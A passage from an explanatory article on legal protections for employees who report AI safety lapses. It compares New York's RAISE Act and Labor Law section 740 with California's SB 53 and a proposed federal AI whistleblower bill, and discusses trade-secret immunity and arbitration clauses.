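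Federal law also protects the engineer if her report contains trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The RAISE Act makes this immunity more useful because a broken safety promise is now a violation that an employee can report. But the immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee said he had taken company documents to give to his lawyer, and a federal judge in Massachusetts let the company's suit against him continue because the facts were still unclear. The engineer would be safer describing the skipped test and letting the attorney general subpoena the records.

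An arbitration clause is a more serious obstacle to a retaliation claim. It sends disputes to a private arbitrator, often confidentially, so a worker who signed one could lose the jury trial that section 740 offers. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court enforced clauses that required employees to arbitrate workplace claims individually.

An arbitration clause would not stop the attorney general from suing the developer over the skipped test. New York's highest court held in *People v. Coventry First* (2009) that an arbitration agreement between private parties does not bind the attorney general. The clause could still keep the engineer's own dispute private, so her colleagues might never learn that she had won.

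New York legislators tried to limit these clauses on 13 May 2026 by passing the Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act, which would void contract terms that waive or limit workers' rights under the Labor Law, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Seyfarth says the act is meant to override court decisions that let employers limit these rights by private agreement. It needs the governor's signature to take effect. Even then, the Federal Arbitration Act would probably override it in many arbitration disputes, though it could still help workers whose contracts shortened the two-year deadline for suing.

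### California's law and the federal bill

The table compares the three sets of protections.

| | Removed New York section | Labor Law 740 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical harm | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
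| Grounds | Unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm | Violation of any law, or danger to public health or safety | Violation of SB 53, or danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk |
| Outside recipients | New York's attorney general | Any public body | California's attorney general or a federal authority |
| Must tell the employer first | No | Usually | No |
| Contracts that block reports | Banned | Not mentioned | Banned |
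| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Not required | Required at large developers |

SB 53 is better tailored to AI companies than section 740 but protects fewer people. A salesperson who overheard that her company had skipped a test would be protected under section 740 but probably not under SB 53, because managing these risks is not her job. Contractors were removed from SB 53 during drafting, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The anonymous channel lets employees warn the company without giving their names, but the company still decides what to do with the warning.

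Critics also doubt that SB 53 does enough for workers who suffer retaliation. A court can order the company to stop, and the order stays in force during an appeal. But the law does not make clear what damages a worker can recover, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Section 740 is clearer because it lists back pay and punitive damages.

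A federal law could give both engineers the same protection. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reported that advocates thought a federal law was necessary even when New York's bill still had its employee section. Days later, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would let workers take retaliation complaints to the US Department of Labor and then to federal court, and employers could not use arbitration clauses to stop them. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026.
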